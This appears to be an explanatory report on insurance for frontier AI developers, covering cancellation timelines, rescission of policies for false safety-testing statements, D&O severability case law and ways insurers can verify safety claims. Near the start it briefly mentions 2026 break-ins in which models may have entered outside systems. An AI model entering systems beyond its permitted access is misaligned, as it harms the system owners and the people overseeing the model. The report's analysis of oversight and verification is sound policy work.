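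Rosanes (2026) found in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that insurers were divided in September on how to treat AI, with no clear standard. If an insurer proposes an exclusion, the developer may therefore find another insurer that will cover the same risk.

Much less is public about the questions insurers ask at renewal, and published accounts do not show what any insurer asks a frontier developer about thresholds or failed tests. After the break-ins of 2026, an underwriter would have good reason to ask whether a developer's models had entered outside systems and whether the developer had searched its old test records. Insurers can add exclusions more easily than they can introduce good questions, because they can attach standard wording without learning anything about the customer.

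### The fictional case on a calendar

Suppose that on September 1 the developer deletes its promise to delay. On October 1 it publishes the new framework and releases a model that the old framework would have required it to delay. The insurer notices and acts on October 10. The $80 million loss occurs on December 1, and the victims claim immediately. The table assumes that the relevant state's statute applies and that the insurer can prove the release increased the risk enough.

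| Date | What happens or what the insurer can do |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2026 | The policy begins |
| June 14 | The insurer's 60-day period for cancelling freely ends |
| September 1 | The developer deletes the promise, which probably gives the insurer no ground to cancel |
| October 1 | The developer releases the model |
| October 10 | The insurer delivers a notice of cancellation or changed terms |
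| October 25 | Cancellation can take effect in New York |
| November 9 | Changed terms can take effect in California |
| December 1 | The model causes the loss and the victims claim |
| December 16 | The insurer can first send a renewal notice |
| February 14, 2027 | Last day for a renewal notice in California |
| March 16 | Last day for a renewal notice in New York, for a jumbo risk |
| April 15 | The policy expires |

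If the New York insurer cancels on October 25, it pays nothing towards the December loss. It would normally refund the premium for the remaining 172 days, about $1.9 million. If it raises the premium to an annual rate of $5 million from that date, it collects about $470,000 more and pays the full $50 million. The California insurer could exclude the new model starting November 9 and pay nothing for this loss, while the developer would keep its $50 million of cover for claims about other models.

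An English insurer with a 30-day cancellation clause could also end the policy on November 9. Without a clause that lets it cancel or change the terms, the insurer would have to pay in December unless it had a defence based on the application.

If the insurer waits for renewal, it pays $50 million in all three places. It can then double the price, exclude the model or decline to renew in April, but none of these steps recovers the money. Waiting would have worked only if the loss and the claims had come after the policy expired.

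Acting early has risks too. If a court later decides that the release did not substantially increase the hazard, the New York cancellation fails and the insurer still owes the $50 million. Before cancelling, an insurer that suspects the application was false must also decide whether to rescind, because cancelling can waive the right to rescind, as it did in DuBeck.

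## Are directors who did not know still covered?

Directors who did not know that an application was false usually keep their cover only if the policy's wording protects them. American courts have repeatedly let insurers rescind directors' and officers' (D&O) policies against people who did nothing wrong, because the person who signed the application knew it was false. Most of these cases concern false financial accounts, but similar clauses would decide a dispute over a false statement about safety testing.

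Suppose the fictional developer also bought a D&O policy. Its chief executive signed an application stating that the company tests every model before release, but knew that it had not tested its most capable model. The head of safety, who is also an officer, knew this too but did not sign. Two outside directors did not know. After the $80 million loss, shareholders sue all four people and the company for misleading investors about testing.

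### One application, three kinds of cover

A D&O policy usually has three parts:

- **Side A** pays directors' and officers' legal costs, settlements and damages when the company does not indemnify them (bear those costs for them), often because it is insolvent or the law forbids it.
- **Side B** reimburses the company when it does indemnify them.
- **Side C** covers the company's own liability. At a listed company, it usually covers only claims about its shares and other securities.

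If the fictional developer stays solvent, it will probably pay for the directors' lawyers and claim the money back under Side B. If the $80 million loss bankrupts it, the directors will need Side A, which Reed Smith (2017) describes as the last resort for protecting their personal assets.

Insurers normally issue all three parts on the basis of one application. PropertyCasualty360's *The D&O Insurance Application* (2015) reproduces a policy form in which the insurer states that it relied on the application in granting cover "under any Coverage Section". Unless other terms limit the insurer's rights, a successful rescission may therefore void all three parts, as Reed Smith warns. An outside director who never saw the application could then lose personal protection.

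Some companies buy a separate Side A policy on top of the main one. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Insuring Agreements* (2015), directors may worry that payments for the company will use up the shared limit. A separate policy solves that problem, but directors could still lose its coverage if the main policy's application was false, because the separate policy's insurer may have relied on it too.

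### Severability of the application and of conduct

Severability clauses stop one insured person's knowledge or misconduct from defeating another's cover. PropertyCasualty360's *Understanding D&O Severability Provisions* (2004) distinguishes two types. Severability of the application determines whose cover the insurer can rescind when an answer on the application is false. Severability of conduct determines whose cover an exclusion removes when someone commits fraud or another excluded act. A director needs both, because an insurer that cannot rescind the director's cover may still use an exclusion to deny the claim.

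The two clauses can treat the same person's knowledge differently. *In Re HealthSouth Corp. Ins. Litigation* (2004), a federal court decision from Alabama, describes a policy that Federal Insurance sold to HealthSouth, a large provider of physical therapy. Under Side C, any insured person's knowledge that the application was false counted against the company, but for certain exclusions only the knowledge of its chief financial officer, president or chairman did.

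If the fictional developer's head of safety had been the only person who knew about the untested model, the company would have lost its Side C cover under HealthSouth's application clause, but that knowledge would not have triggered those exclusions against the company.

### Policies with no severability clause

The same judge reached opposite results in two cases about the same company because its policies had different wording. In July 1972 Jack Shapiro, the president of Giant Stores, applied for $5 million of D&O cover. He answered no when asked on the form whether any director or officer knew of an act or error that might lead to a claim, and he attached accounts that grossly overstated the company's earnings. A court later convicted him of securities fraud.

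In *Shapiro v. American Home Assur. Co* (1984), the D&O policy had no severability clause, and a federal court in Massachusetts held that the insurer could refuse cover to every director and officer, whatever they had known. The judge, Robert Keeton, rejected the agency reasoning that a court had used in earlier litigation over Penn Central. He thought it unrealistic to treat Shapiro, the president, as the other directors' agent, since junior officers and outside directors had no control over him.

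Keeton relied on the contract instead. The question on the form covered what any director or officer knew. Each director was likely to be liable for all of a loss that another had caused, so Shapiro's knowledge affected the insurer's risk for everyone. Keeton also rejected the argument that the policy was a series of separate contracts, because Giant had negotiated it as a unit and paid a single premium.

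His point about shared liability is weaker today. In most federal shareholder lawsuits, under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a defendant who did not knowingly break the law generally owes only a share of the loss that reflects their responsibility. The insurer may still have to pay for such a director's defence.

Giant also had policies covering claims about its share offerings. The main one provided that it "shall be construed as a separate contract with each Insured". In *Shapiro v. American Home Assur. Co* (1985), Keeton held that other people's fraud did not defeat the cover of Alfred Bloom, Giant's executive vice president, or Mario DePalo, its assistant treasurer. He assumed that neither had taken part in it. The clause did not mention false applications, but the banks handling the share sale had demanded the insurance to protect themselves against the company's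 misstatements. Letting one person's deception void everyone's cover would have defeated that purpose.

DePalo delivered the false accounts to the insurance broker himself, but he kept his cover because he had not prepared or signed them and had not personally stated that they were true. A developer's risk manager who unknowingly forwards a false test report could make the same argument under similar policy wording.

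### Recent decisions

Reed Smith attributes the lack of recent D&O rescission rulings to changes in policy terms. Borja and colleagues describe newer cases on innocent insureds, but these cases conflict and mostly concern other kinds of insurance.

In Continental Casualty v Marshall Granger (2013), a federal court in New York stated the traditional rule that an insurer may rescind even against insureds who knew nothing of the misstatement. A Georgia court went further in ProAssurance v Smith (2016), where a lawyer who had stolen more than $1 million from clients told the insurer he knew of no errors that might lead to a claim. His innocent partner relied on clauses protecting people who had not taken part in or concealed wrongdoing. The court held that these clauses did not protect him because rescission meant there had never been a contract. A clause meant to protect innocent directors should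 therefore refer expressly to rescission and the insurance application.

The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit was more generous in Evanston v Agape (2016). An insurer tried to rescind a nursing home's professional liability policy after discovering that one of the home's doctors was practising under a stolen identity. The court preserved cover for the innocent insureds, partly because the policy had no express term voiding everyone's cover for one person's misrepresentation. It also thought that letting one corrupt applicant deprive the others of cover would not serve the public interest.

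The company itself may sometimes count as innocent. In Everest v Tri-State Bancshares (2016), a bank's vice president had embezzled nearly $2 million, then signed an application stating that the bank knew of nothing likely to lead to a claim. A Louisiana court declined to attribute his knowledge to the bank because he had lied in his own interest and against the bank's. The fictional developer would struggle to make this argument if its chief executive had lied to get the company cheaper insurance.

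Innocent directors have less hope of such leniency in California, where section 650 of the Insurance Code applies rescission to all insureds unless the contract provides otherwise. The law firm K&L Gates argues that courts deciding D&O cases should instead follow First American Title v Lawson, a 2003 New Jersey decision in which an innocent insured kept cover.

### When the signer's knowledge counts against everyone

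Under a partial severability clause, most colleagues' knowledge does not count against innocent directors, but the knowledge of whoever signed the application does. Some versions also count the knowledge of particular executives, such as the chief executive, whether or not they signed. In the fictional case, the chief executive signed, so neither version would protect the outside directors.

The directors of Cutter & Buck, a sportswear company in Washington state, had a policy with a clause of this kind. In April 2000 the company sent goods to three distributors and recorded the shipments as sales, although the distributors were only holding the goods until the company found real buyers. When the distributors returned the unsold stock a year later, managers hid the returns. The chief financial officer, Steve Lowber, signed the next D&O renewal application, which required copies of the company's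 accounts.

Fran Conley, an outside director, learned of the transactions in July 2002, after becoming interim chief executive. Managers had not told her or the other outside directors about them. She began an investigation, and the company disclosed the problem. Its insurer, Genesis, rescinded the policy that December.

In *Cutter & Buck, Inc. v. Genesis Insurance* (2004), a federal court upheld the rescission against every director and officer, including Conley. The clause stopped one person's knowledge from counting against another "except for material information known to the person or persons who signed the Application". The court held that Lowber's knowledge counted against everyone because Lowber had signed the application. The company lost its cover too, because the clause protected only individual directors and officers. The appeals court affirmed in August 2005, according to *Ninth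 Circuit Affirms Cutter & Buck Rescission*.

The company's broker had asked Genesis to "Provide Severability to the Application" but did not suggest any wording. The underwriter drafted a clause under which the signer's knowledge still counted against everyone, and the broker did not object. He later testified that the industry used the term "severability" to separate "white hats" from "dark hats". The court found no evidence that he had told Genesis he wanted to protect directors from the signer's knowledge.

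The court also treated the company's annual report and securities filings as part of the application, because the form required them. Genesis had downloaded some of these documents itself when the company was slow to send them. If a D&O application requires a developer's safety framework or published risk reports, the signer may be vouching for those documents as well as the answers on the form.

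Two disputes over the internet property company Homestore had similar results. Board Options' *Even Innocent Directors and Officers May See D&O Policies Rescinded* explains that the appeals court relied on the negotiated severability wording in both Cutter & Buck and Federal Insurance v Homestore (2005).

The California Court of Appeal reached the same result in 2006 in TIG v Homestore, described in Troutman's *California Insurance*. The clause let the insurer rescind the whole policy if the signer knew of a material misstatement. If the signer did not know, the insurer could rescind only against the people who did. The insureds argued that innocent people should keep their cover even if the signer was dishonest. The court rejected this reading because the clause would then have treated signers almost the same as everyone else.

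These clauses make the choice of signer important. If the fictional chief executive had honestly believed the answer about testing and only the head of safety had known the truth, a Cutter & Buck clause would have preserved the outside directors' cover. An insurer therefore has good reason to require the head of safety's signature too. Someone who knew about the testing would then be vouching for the answer, but the outside directors' cover would also depend on one more person's honesty.

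### When each person answers only for their own knowledge

Full severability protects every individual who did not know that the application was false, even if the signer knew. The HealthSouth policy treated the form as a "separate application for coverage by each of the Insured Persons" and barred the insurer from attributing one person's knowledge to another.

Eleven current or former HealthSouth officers and employees pleaded guilty in a fraud investigation into the company's finances. Ten insurers sued to rescind the company's policies or to establish that they owed nothing. For the purposes of its ruling, the court assumed that HealthSouth had supplied materially false financial information and that the insurers would not have sold the policies had they known. It still held that the severability clauses prevented the insurers from rescinding against everyone regardless of involvement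 in the fraud. Federal, which provided the first layer of coverage, was not seeking to rescind against 13 named individuals.

The court also read the D&O clause as limiting rescission to knowing misstatements, although Alabama law would otherwise have allowed it for some innocent ones. Full severability can therefore protect a signer who made an honest mistake. Without such wording, an unqualified answer can lead to rescission. Miller Nash's *When the Application is the Risk (of Rescission)* describes Medical Mutual v Gnik (2024), in which a clinic answered no when asked whether regulators had ever investigated any of its employees. The Fourth Circuit allowed rescission under Virginia law without proof that the clinic meant to deceive.

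Full severability has previously protected individuals who did not know of misstatements. Anderson Kill (2023) cites Atlantic Permanent v American Casualty (1988), in which the Fourth Circuit let the insurer rescind only against those who knew.

A director's protection also depends on the policies above the first layer. In 2001–02 HealthSouth had $200 million of D&O cover, of which Federal's first policy provided $10 million. None of the higher policies contained its own severability clause. Most adopted the terms of the policies below except where they stated otherwise, but Zurich had added wording about its reliance on HealthSouth's public reports. Insurers in the layers above Zurich argued that they could use this wording too. A developer could therefore negotiate excellent protection for directors in its first policy and still leave doubt about whether the higher policies would cover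 them.

### Cover that the insurer cannot rescind

The strongest protection is a clause waiving the insurer's right to rescind. The D&O Diary (2010), a blog about D&O insurance, reports that many insurers were willing to make a policy non-rescindable, sometimes only for Side A. Other insurers would agree that people who knew of a misstatement would lose cover only for claims about the misstated matter. Under that compromise, the fictional chief executive would lose cover for the lawsuit about testing but keep it for an unrelated claim.

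Non-rescindable Side A cover protects dishonest executives as well as innocent directors, at least for a time. The insurer must then rely on exclusions to avoid paying for fraud. In the cable company Adelphia's policy, the fraud exclusion applied only after a "final adjudication" of deliberate dishonesty. Under similar wording, the insurer could have to pay for the fictional chief executive's lawyers until a court made such a finding, which might never happen if the lawsuit settled first.

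Even without a non-rescindable policy, an insurer cannot always stop paying as soon as it alleges a false application. Adelphia went bankrupt in 2002 after admitting that its accounts were false, and its insurers announced that they had rescinded its D&O policies. *Insurers Must Advance Defense Costs under Unilaterally Rescinded D&O Policy* (2004) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered them to pay defence costs while the dispute continued. The finance magazine CFO quotes the judge as saying, "Insurance carriers do not function as courts of law," and reports that five former executives were each to receive $300,000.

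The ruling may not help directors elsewhere, because it depended partly on unusual facts. The insurers had not returned the premiums, and an order in the bankruptcy prevented the judge from deciding whether rescission was justified. The insurers could also reclaim what they paid if they won. Still, early payment can matter greatly to an outside director, who may need lawyers for years before a court rules on the application.

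### Who keeps cover in the fictional case?

The table shows how the four wordings apply to the shareholders' lawsuit, assuming that the law allows rescission and that no exclusion already applies. The last column combines non-rescindable Side A coverage with a partial severability clause for Sides B and C.

| | No severability | Partial severability | Full severability, as at HealthSouth | Non-rescindable Side A |
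|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, who knew and signed | Loses cover | Loses cover | Loses cover | Keeps Side A |
| Head of safety, who knew but did not sign | Loses cover | Loses cover | Loses cover | Keeps Side A |
| Outside directors, who did not know | Lose cover | Lose cover | Keep cover | Keep Side A |
| Company: Side B | Loses cover | Loses cover | Probably keeps cover for costs it pays for the outside directors | Loses cover |
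| Company: Side C | Loses cover | Loses cover | Loses cover | Loses cover |

The outcome in the last column depends heavily on whether the company is solvent. A solvent company that spends $6 million defending the outside directors cannot recover the money from the insurer, but if the company is insolvent and cannot pay, Side A covers their defence. Under full severability, the insurer would probably pay the $6 million in either case, up to the policy limit and after any retention.

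A prior-knowledge exclusion could change the outcomes in the table. Giant's application provided that if any director or officer knew of facts that might lead to a claim, the policy would not cover claims arising from those facts. Keeton held that this gave the insurer a defence against all the directors, separate from rescission. Borja and colleagues warn that a severability clause often applies only to rescission, so it does not restore cover that such an exclusion removes.

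In the fictional case, an exclusion like Giant's could leave the outside directors without cover for the lawsuit about testing, even if the insurer had promised never to rescind. Outside directors need an exclusion worded like Adelphia's, which was narrower because it referred to what the particular director or officer had known and failed to disclose.

### Composite policies in England

Under English law, innocent directors can make an argument that Keeton rejected in 1984. English law treats a composite policy as separate contracts, one with each insured, because each has a different interest to protect. A D&O policy is composite, since each director insures against his or her own liability. A joint policy, by contrast, covers people with the same interest, such as the co-owners of a house.

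The leading case, New Hampshire Insurance v MGN, arose in the 1990s from the collapse of Robert Maxwell's business empire. It established that one company's failure to disclose facts did not entitle the insurers to avoid the cover of innocent companies under the same composite policy.

How this works under the Insurance Act 2015 is less certain. The policy in Delos named three companies as insureds for the ship, which raised the question of what would happen to the others' cover if one breached its duty. The trial judge did not decide how a composite policy affects avoidance. The Court of Appeal found no breach and did not decide the remaining issues.

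Section 4 of the Act could be a problem for the fictional outside directors because it treats an individual, like a company, as knowing whatever the people who arrange the insurance know. The insurer could argue that the chief executive arranged the outside directors' cover by signing the application, so each of them counts as knowing about the untested model. It could also argue that the false answer was part of every director's presentation, so even the honest directors breached the duty.

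The outside directors could reply that, even if they were in breach, they had not acted deliberately or recklessly. Section 4 attributes knowledge to them only for deciding what they had to disclose, and does not attribute anyone else's dishonesty to them. If a court agreed, the proportionate remedies would apply to them, and they might keep part of their cover while the chief executive lost all of it. Until a court decides the point, an express severability clause is much safer than relying on the policy being composite.

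### Does severability make directors less careful?

Severability protects people who could not have prevented the false statement. Keeton noted that companies had bought more D&O insurance partly because outsiders were reluctant to serve as directors without protection. A frontier developer needs independent directors who will question its executives, and it will find them harder to recruit if one executive's lie can put their savings at risk.

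But the insurer is also innocent, and severability increases its risk. Keeton thought a company should expect to pay a higher premium for severability. It may also weaken directors' reasons to check what management tells the insurer. Under a partial clause, an outside director protects his or her own cover by reading the application and asking the evaluation team about it. A director with a full clause is less likely to learn anything that would put that cover at risk if he or she asks no questions.

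Cutter & Buck suggests that the threat of losing cover does little to make applications accurate when managers conceal the truth. The company's outside directors had good reason to want an accurate application, but managers hid the transactions from them and the auditors. Conley found out only after she became chief executive. The threat might work better for some statements about AI safety, because outside directors can check them without technical expertise. A director who cannot judge whether a biological-weapons test was well designed can still ask for a list of released models and the date on which staff tested each one. In the fictional case, that list would have revealed the untested model.

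Taking away innocent directors' cover is a harsh way to encourage them to check the company's safety answers, particularly since few are likely to understand the severability clause. The insurer could instead require a board committee to compare the answers with test records before anyone signs. Full severability could then protect the individuals, while senior executives' knowledge still counted against the company under Side C. That would keep some pressure on the company, although its shareholders would bear much of the cost if it lost cover.

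The clause should also deal with deliberate ignorance:

> The insurer may not rescind any individual's cover because of a false or incomplete application unless that individual knew of the misstatement or omission when cover began. An individual who suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it is treated as having known. One individual's knowledge does not count against another, even if the individual who knew signed the application. This clause also applies to any exclusion for facts known before cover began, and to every policy above this one that adopts its terms.

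## Does the threat of losing cover make developers' statements more reliable?

The threat of losing cover gives a developer a reason to answer its insurer truthfully. That reason is weak if the developer places little value on the cover, if the insurer is unlikely to find a misstatement or to act on one, or if the people responsible would not suffer as a result.

Suppose the fictional developer knows that it never tested its most capable model. The insurer would charge $10 million if it knew this, but will charge $4 million if the developer lies. The chance of a $50 million claim during the year is 15%, and the insurer checks answers only after a claim. Lying saves a certain $6 million but risks losing cover worth $7.5 million on average. In England, where the insurer keeps a liar's premium, the developer gains on average by lying unless the insurer would catch the lie and win the dispute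 at least 80% of the time. In New York, where the insurer normally returns the premium, the threshold is 87%.

This calculation leaves out shareholder lawsuits, regulators' penalties and executives' honesty, any of which may matter more than $6 million. It suggests that rescission alone is a weak deterrent if insurers rarely check developers' statements or often fail when they try to rescind. The deterrent is weaker still for a developer that no insurer would knowingly cover. If that developer lies and then suffers a loss, rescission leaves it no worse off than if it had told the truth, apart from legal costs and, in England, the lost premium.

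### How much developers value cover

Losing liability insurance may not hurt a frontier developer much, since the available limits are already far below the claims it faces. Ordinary suppliers need insurance partly because business customers refuse to deal with them without it. Customers have less power over a frontier developer because it has so few competitors. According to CSIS, even large customers report accepting contract terms they would refuse from any other kind of supplier. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

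Such caps reduce the liability a developer needs to insure, but they do not bind outsiders injured by its model. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on frontier AI that insurance would probably not work without liability. A company that expects not to pay for harm has little reason to buy cover or to fear losing it.

Trout adds that overconfident companies buy less insurance than they should, which is one reason he wants governments to make it compulsory. If a developer could not operate without cover, the threat of losing it would be serious even if the policy's limit were low. For now, executives probably worry more about losing their directors' and officers' (D&O) cover, which protects their own savings.

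### Checking answers only after a loss

Security specialists often complain that insurers accept an applicant's answers, collect the premium and look for mistakes only when a claim arrives. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* blames competition, which leads insurers to ask vague questions and postpone expensive checks. After Travelers sued International Control Services in 2022, Forrester's *Who’s Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* observed that insurers commonly relied on questionnaires without requiring evidence or continued monitoring.

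An insurer can save a lot of money on small customers by checking their security only after they claim. With 1,000 customers paying $5,000 each, it would earn $5 million in premiums but spend $20 million if it gave each one a $20,000 technical review. If 2% of them claim, reviewing only those customers would cost $400,000. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models this as a game in which the policyholder decides whether to exaggerate its security to get a lower premium, and the insurer decides whether to audit after a claim.

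The argument that checking costs too much is much weaker for a frontier developer. A $400,000 audit would cost a tenth of the fictional developer's premium and less than 1% of its limit. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million already get disproportionate attention. Early cyber insurers did check applicants before offering cover. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes how applicants handed over the results of intrusion tests and the insurer then carried out a "top-to-bottom physical and technical analysis". Application forms also warned that knowingly giving false information was a crime in many states. Insurers later moved away from such thorough inspections, partly because they feared losing customers, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face the same pressure.

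Checking a developer's statements only after a claim also does nothing to prevent the loss. A developer that falsely says it tests its models may go years without a claim, paying too little for cover while the insurer learns nothing. Meanwhile, honest developers must compete with a company that has saved the cost of testing. Once $50 million is at stake, the insurer has a strong motive to search the application for any mistake, including an innocent one. California forbids this practice, known as post-claims underwriting, in health insurance. Courts are more tolerant of it in commercial insurance. In Kurtz, the insurer kept its right to rescind even though it had never investigated a changed answer.

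Insurers may also trust their customers too readily. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. These surveys mainly concern companies that use AI, and underwriters might be more sceptical of a frontier developer.

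### How often insurers act, and whom it hurts

It is hard to find good figures on how often insurers rescind commercial policies or refuse claims because of misrepresentation. Court judgments are a poor substitute because most disputes settle, and many English ones go to confidential arbitration. Gallagher cites a survey about AI-related losses in which just over half of the respondents with losses were fully covered, 44% were partly covered and 3% were uninsured. These figures do not show how often a false answer caused the shortfall, which can have other causes such as a retention, a low limit or an exclusion.

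They do count against the prediction on the Shostack blog that no customer will ever receive a payout from AI insurance. According to CSIS, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also point out that existing policies are already paying some AI claims.

In the fictional case, an insurer that finds a false answer could save $50 million by using it to avoid paying. However, it must prove what it would have done had it known the truth, and a public fight with a famous customer could put off others. It may also have an easier defence, which is that the policy doesn't cover the claim. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction, because of how the claimants had framed their case. If the policy's wording excludes a claim, the developer gains nothing from having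 answered honestly.

Even a successful rescission may not affect the people who made the statement untrue. The company's shareholders bear the loss, while the manager who cut a test short may never have seen the insurance application and may have left before the claim. The executive who signed the application has more to lose if the same false statement affects the directors and officers (D&O) policy, although severability clauses often protect the others insured under it.

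Executives in the American nuclear industry have faced more personal consequences than a loss of insurance. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Trout cites a case in which INPO gave the federal regulator damaging information about one plant owner, whose chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Executives are likely to fear losing their jobs more than an insurance dispute paid for by shareholders.

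### Can insurers improve on cyber insurance?

Trout is the leading advocate of using insurance to make frontier AI safer. His employer, AIUC, would benefit from greater demand for AI insurance, though he says he finished his main research before joining and without its funding. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think AIUC's warnings about unpriced AI risk are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

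In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the academics Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers will do little for safety. They say most cyber insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry because they cannot reliably assess its security. They expect AI insurers to do the same, since past losses are a poor guide to the risks of a fast-changing technology and few insurers can afford the necessary experts. A developer would then get no discount for proving that it tests its models well.

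Pricing by revenue also weakens the insurer's legal remedies. If the answer about testing never affected the premium, the insurer will struggle to prove that a truthful answer would have raised it. The insurer could still rescind the policy if it would have refused cover, but it would need evidence that it had refused other developers who admitted they didn't test. The developer's lawyer would ask for every comparable application the insurer had accepted.

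Trout replies that insurers do not need precise prices to influence customers, because they can refuse cover to companies without specified safeguards, as they did with multi-factor authentication. He also points to closer monitoring. A study of American drivers found that those who let insurers monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored.

His strongest example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. It covers only INPO members, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. Owners of a mutual have reason to expose each other's false statements because they share the cost of claims.

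Trout therefore proposes that governments require a few frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Developers could not use captive insurers to meet the requirement. He expects ordinary insurers to be unwilling to supply that much cover, so developers would have to form a mutual or the government would have to make insurers pool the risk. Engineers lent by the developers could help a mutual judge whether a rival's account of its testing was credible.

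The nuclear comparison has limits. Three Mile Island happened while American Nuclear Insurers was already covering plant operators, and Trout accepts that sceptics have a point here. Nuclear operators also face a federal regulator that can revoke their licences, so later improvements can't be attributed to insurers alone. And a reactor changes far less between inspections than a frontier developer's models do.

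Like nuclear power, frontier AI has a few large policyholders, which makes close inspection affordable. But the mutual insurer that Trout recommends does not exist, and today's market looks more like the one Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Both sides agree that governments should require more disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff would also have governments require audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to demand them.

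### Three ways to verify a safety claim

An insurer can accept the developer's word, pay for an outside audit, or monitor the developer throughout the year. The table applies each method to the statement "We test every model before release."

| Method | What the insurer sees | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | A signed answer, perhaps with supporting documents | A skipped test that the signer does not know about or conceals |
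| Outside audit | A sample of releases checked against original test records | Changes after the audit, or records that the developer withholds |
| Continuous monitoring | An alert when the developer releases a model without a matching test record | A poorly designed test, or a model that never enters the monitored system |

Self-attestation is cheap and gives the insurer a clear statement to rely on in court. But a careless developer can make the same statement as a careful one without paying for the tests needed to support it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that credible outside audits would reduce this problem and could give honest developers evidence to use in court.

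An audit's reliability depends on the auditor's access and independence. CSIS reports that Illinois and New York require frontier developers to obtain outside audits, but neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence. Connecticut will start a voluntary pilot in July 2027 under which the state may license up to five verification organisations. A bill in Ohio would give verified companies some protection from lawsuits, but they could lose it by misleading the verifier or concealing risks they discovered later. CSIS favours licensed verifiers, but its research received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea.

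Continuous monitoring suits facts that a computer can record, such as whether a safeguard is switched on. Trout and colleagues recommend starting with frequent audits, then forming partnerships with cloud companies and model providers that can already see much of what policyholders do. This could work well for a bank that uses a frontier model. But if the policyholder is the frontier developer, the model provider would be reporting on its own conduct. The insurer would need its own access to the developer's release and test records, which the developer may refuse to protect security or trade secrets.

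Every method still requires judgment. Anthropic's outside testing partner, for example, did not notice for months that its test environment was connected to the internet. For a policy with a $50 million limit, the most sensible combination is probably a thorough audit before cover begins, automatic reports of a few measurable facts during the year, and signed answers about matters only the developer's staff would know, such as objections to a release.

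### Who bears the loss after rescission?

If the insurer rescinds a liability policy, the developer has to pay its victims itself, and they go uncompensated for whatever it cannot pay. Suppose the fictional developer has only $30 million left when the $80 million claim arrives. With the policy in force, the insurer pays $50 million, the developer pays $30 million and the victims recover the full amount. After rescission, they recover only the developer's $30 million.

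The developer pays $30 million either way, so the whole $50 million penalty falls on the victims, who had no part in the application. Rescission is therefore a poor deterrent for a company that expects a large enough accident would bankrupt it with or without cover. It saves the insurer money, which is fair as between the insurer and a dishonest developer but harsh on the victims.

The law often lets victims claim directly from an insolvent company's liability insurer. In England they can do so under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, and New York and California let people with unpaid judgments sue the insurer. But victims generally acquire only the rights the policyholder had, so if the insurer could have rescinded the developer's policy, it can usually raise the same defence against the victims.

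### How compulsory motor insurance protects victims

Motor insurance works differently because its main purpose is to compensate accident victims. Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire followed, according to CSIS.

Under section 151 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a motor insurer generally has to pay a victim who wins a judgment against its policyholder, even if it was entitled to avoid the policy. Until November 2019, the insurer could escape this duty by getting a court to declare, after the accident, that the driver had misled it. It must now have obtained that declaration before the accident. The insurer can recover from the policyholder whatever it paid beyond its liability under the policy. New York likewise prevents insurers from rescinding compulsory motor cover retroactively against innocent victims, but lets them invoke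 fraud against the person who committed it.

A similar rule for AI liability would have these effects in the fictional case, under English law:

- If a solvent developer lied, the insurer would pay the victims $50 million and recover it from the developer. The developer would bear the full $80 million, as it does now.
- If a solvent developer made an honest mistake and had paid 40% of the right premium, the insurer would pay $50 million and recover $30 million, leaving it to bear $20 million.
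- If the developer had only $30 million left, the victims could recover the full $80 million, but only if the law paid them before the insurer. If the insurer's $50 million claim ranked equally with the victims' remaining $30 million, they would recover about $61 million in total.

The rule would thus barely change the developer's own incentives. It would mainly affect the insurer, which could no longer rely on finding a mistake after the loss. The insurer would have to pay first and then bear the risk that the developer could not repay it. It would therefore have a much stronger reason to audit a developer before selling the policy, especially if the developer was short of money.

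A rule protecting victims would raise premiums, including for honest developers. Insurers might also refuse to sell the cover, since no law obliges them to insure frontier developers. Insurers have told Trout that, for catastrophic AI risks, they might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars for a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects cover to be unavailable at limits well above $500 million. The rule would therefore work best alongside compulsory insurance and some arrangement to guarantee that cover is available. If insurance stayed voluntary, a developer could avoid the higher premiums by going without, and its victims would be no better protected than before.

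### Could harsh penalties discourage testing?

A developer that records a bad test result creates evidence that its insurer, its victims and regulators might later use against it. This risk can discourage record-keeping, as it has in cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes do not want investigators to record which safeguards were in place during an attack. Trout agrees, and says some lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. These lawyers mainly feared lawsuits by victims, but the same records could help an insurer prove that an insurance application was false.

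Disclosure rules only partly stop companies from deliberately staying ignorant. Even the English duty to make a reasonable search does not require a company to run a new test before buying insurance.

The insurer can use its pricing to remove much of the temptation to avoid testing. Suppose it charges $4 million if a model passes a test and $10 million if it fails, and the developer thinks failure has a 20% chance. If the insurer also charges $4 million for an untested model, testing raises the expected premium by $1.2 million. If it charges $10 million for an untested model, testing lowers the expected premium by $4.8 million, which gives the developer good reason to test and to keep records proving that it did.

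All-or-nothing rescission for honest mistakes puts developers that keep detailed records at a disadvantage, because those records give the insurer more material in which to find a discrepancy. In New York, a developer could lose its entire policy over one overlooked result that contradicts its application, while a competitor with sparse records would be harder to catch. England's proportionate remedy reduces this risk.

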